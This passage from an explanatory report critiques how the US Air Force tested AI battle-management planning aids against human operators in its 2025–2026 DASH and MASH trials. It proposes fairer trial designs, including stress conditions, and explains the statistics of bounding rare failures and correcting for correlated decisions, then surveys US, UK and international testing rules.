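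Ohlund explained much of the gap in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a drifting Navy vessel, and gave them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Others were more senior, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. The organisers gave everyone about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents beforehand and deliberately put the operators under stress.

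The software and the people had the same documents, but the company behind the 97% figure had first put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its program. A fairer comparison would give people an equally tidy briefing or add the company's preparation time to the software's time. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* makes a similar qualification.

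Under these conditions, people were working partly outside their expertise, so the 48% score doesn't measure how often experienced planners succeed with problems they know. The result still has some value, because a real war would also produce unfamiliar problems and tired people.

Choosing the best of several programs also makes the software look better than it is. If seven programs each have a true success rate of 85% and each produces 20 plans, there is about a 74% chance that at least one will score 95% or more by luck. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one in DASH 3, but the winning program would probably score lower on new problems. The comparable figure for people is the best crew's score, which the release doesn't include.

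The scenario may also have avoided a known weakness. Staff manually announced weather effects such as closed airfields because of limits in the simulation. The trial therefore provides little evidence of whether the software had learned to allow for cloud.

Breaking Defense reports only that "the Air Force" evaluated the plans. Neither its article nor the official release gives the number of plans or operators, identifies the judges, or says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Knowing this could raise or lower a judge's scores, because some officers distrust AI and others were promoting the project.

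Most importantly, there is no score for the plans that operators chose with the software's help. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, predicts in the Dayton Daily News that teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. To show this in DASH 3, the teams would have had to score above 97%. Operators may be able to add something, since Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

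The trials provide even less evidence on explanations and cognitive load. In DASH 2 the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and an operator said the reasons increased battle managers' confidence. However, the published results don't compare the software with and without reasons. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that specialists collected data on the operators' cognitive load, but it gives no figures.

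### MASH and the trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three planning steps in a trial named MASH. One program proposed actions, a second matched weapon systems to them, and a third built whole courses of action around the matches. Errors can accumulate along such a chain. If each program were right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right on about 73% of problems (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

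A captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the software they could complete five or six in that time. During that week the team had practiced, and developers sitting behind the operators had changed the software in response to their comments. The operators also served as the software's expert evaluators. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but people who have helped to shape a product may judge it leniently.

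In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled those of the previous trials, but he gave no percentages. The Turkish newspaper article *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?* (Ekonomim) reports about 100 personnel, a figure that may include programmers and organisers.

The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026 and described it in September, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Crews worked with and without the companies' software, and the rules of engagement changed while they planned. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Frost says that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's cognitive resources. Henley's article gives no measurements to support this, although a photo caption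 in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes specialists analysing operators' workload data during the trial.

### A trial that separates the effects

A better trial would give every arrangement the same problems, data and time. The scores below are invented:

| Arrangement | Workable plans |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 60% |
| Aid alone, using its top-ranked plan | 80% |
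| Person with advice | 78% |
| Person with advice and reasons | 84% |
| The same, with the aid always handling refuelling | 85% |
| The same, with the aid handling refuelling only when the load is high | 89% |
| The same amount of help with refuelling, at unrelated times | 85% |

In this example, advice raises the person's score by 18 points, but the person with advice still does slightly worse than the aid alone. Adding reasons raises the score by another six points, putting the team ahead of the aid alone. Adaptive help with refuelling scores four points higher than constant help. It also scores higher than the same amount of help given at unrelated times, so the timing seems to matter. A trial with only the first two rows, like the published comparison from DASH 3, could show only that the aid beats an unaided person.

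The organisers should also report results separately for problems where the aid was right and problems where it was wrong, so that readers can see all four reliance outcomes. They should measure speed as the time until the operator commits to a plan. NASA-TLX ratings and a second task could show whether the operator had any spare capacity while reaching that plan.

Each operator could work both alone and with advice, with half starting alone and half starting with advice, and the problems rotated so that neither condition gets the easier ones. This removes steady differences in skill from the comparison, but it works less well for testing the effect of explanations. An operator who learns from the aid's explanations that it ignores cloud will remember this after the explanations are removed, so different people should work with and without them.

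Both groups should include novices and experienced planners, and both should work on familiar and unfamiliar problems. An aid may help most when operators know little about a task. For example, a sergeant in DASH 2 said that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems, and the software could suggest options he would have missed. But someone who doesn't know those systems is also less able to notice when a suggestion is wrong.

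Developers should stop changing the software before the final test, and the test should use problems they have not seen. Otherwise they may have fixed exactly the faults that the test would have found.

Judges who had no part in making the plans should then score them in a common format, without knowing where each came from. Two judges should score every plan, because "workable" is partly a matter of opinion. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

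κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each judge calls half the plans workable, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. With agreement that modest, a difference of a few points between two arrangements could depend on who did the judging. Simulating the plans would provide a second check.

### Making things go wrong

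An aid that helps on a good day may do harm on a bad one, so a trial should include bad days:

| Condition | How to create it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Plant a plan that relies on an infrared weapon in cloud, with the weather report on hand | Whether the operator rejects it |
| Lost data | Cut off reports on friendly aircraft without announcing it | Whether the aid warns the operator, and whether the operator notices |
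| Time pressure | Allow 2, 10 or 30 minutes for similar problems | How often operators check the advice |
| Long shift | Plant equally obvious errors in the first and eighth hours | The change in how many errors operators catch |
| Failure of the aid | Switch it off during a busy period | The time until the next workable plan |

DASH 3 put its operators under time pressure but had no version with less pressure for comparison, so it can't show what effect the pressure had. Lost data is also a realistic problem. A captain who took part in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that the software sometimes failed to recognise a message.

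The test of recovery needs a control group that never had the aid. Suppose operators need 12 minutes to produce a workable plan after the aid stops. If people who have planned by hand all day need 11 minutes for the same problem, the aid has done its users little harm. If the manual planners need only five minutes, the aid has probably left its users less aware of the situation.

Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, which is too many to test with every arrangement. Combinations that include wrong advice under time pressure deserve priority, because operators are least able to check advice when they are short of time.

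If an aid is normally right 97% of the time, about three in every 100 recommendations are wrong. Trial organisers who plant 30 errors per 100 will collect results faster, but operators will soon notice that the aid is unreliable and check it more carefully than they would on a real watch. It is better to keep wrong advice rare and recruit more operators.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

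Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. How reassuring this is depends on how many outputs the team checked.

Suppose a dangerous failure has probability p in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np ≈ 3 and:

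p ≈ 3 / n

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But 20 perfect trials cannot rule out a failure rate of one in ten, because an aid that failed that often would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time. After a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, so the organisers would need about 470 trials in total to bring it back to 1%.

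Some failures can be measured on only a fraction of the aid's recommendations. Suppose the Air Force wants to show that operators accept dangerous advice less than 1% of the time when the aid offers it. It would need a trial in which the aid offers about 300 pieces of dangerous advice and operators accept none. If 3% of the aid's recommendations were dangerous, the trial would need about 10,000 recommendations to include those 300. Programmers can run an aid alone thousands of times overnight, but a trial with operators can go only as fast as they work.

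### Why 300 decisions may not be 300 trials

The 3 / n rule assumes that one result doesn't help to predict another. The 6,000 solutions from one program in DASH 2 break this assumption because they answered about 20 problems. If the program ignored cloud, many of its solutions to a cloudy problem would be wrong for the same reason. The company that could have gone from 70% to over 90% with one fix is a likely example, because that fix would have removed at least two-thirds of its errors.

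One operator's decisions are also correlated. A careful operator may reject all 300 dangerous plans while a colleague accepts every one. Suppose 5% of operators always miss a certain kind of error and the rest never do. A trial with ten operators has a 60% chance of including nobody from the 5%, and it would then find no failures however many decisions each person made. Operators also learn, tire and remember earlier problems, which further correlates their decisions. When a crew discusses its decisions, the whole crew may provide little more than one independent source of evidence.

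Statisticians often allow for this with a design effect. If each operator makes m decisions and ρ measures how similar one operator's results are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical:

effective number of trials = total decisions / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here is what 300 decisions without a failure would be worth if ρ were 0.1:

| Operators | Decisions each | Effective number of trials | Upper bound |
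|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 5 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 30 | 77 | 3.9% |

With ρ at 0.1, ten operators could not match 300 people making one decision each, however many decisions they made, because the effective number of trials from ten people can never exceed 100. The correction is also approximate, because the organisers cannot estimate ρ for failures that never occurred in the trial. They would have to take a value from less serious errors or from earlier trials.

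### What the rules require

US, UK and international rules call for testing and training in general terms. The January 2023 version of Pentagon directive 3000.09, which applies to weapons with autonomous functions, requires realistic testing, operator training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The directive may not cover a planning aid that isn't part of a weapon. The Pentagon's broader AI principles, adopted in 2020 and reaffirmed in 2021 guidance, call for testing within defined uses and for personnel with an appropriate understanding of the technology.

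The 2021 guidance was still in use in the autumn of 2026. In a new strategy, Air Force Materiel Command, which equips the service, tells its staff to follow the guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The command also plans to teach AI literacy to staff in all roles.

The UK Ministry of Defence issued its main directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It calls for testing throughout a system's life and for suitably trained users. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires the UK and other parties to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be lawful. The US has not ratified that protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

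Both countries have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is not legally binding, but it calls for rigorous testing and for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, backed another non-binding declaration that covers testing and training. The UK backed it, but the US and China did not.

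These documents do not set a minimum number of trials or a maximum failure rate for decision aids, so the people who run each programme have to choose both.
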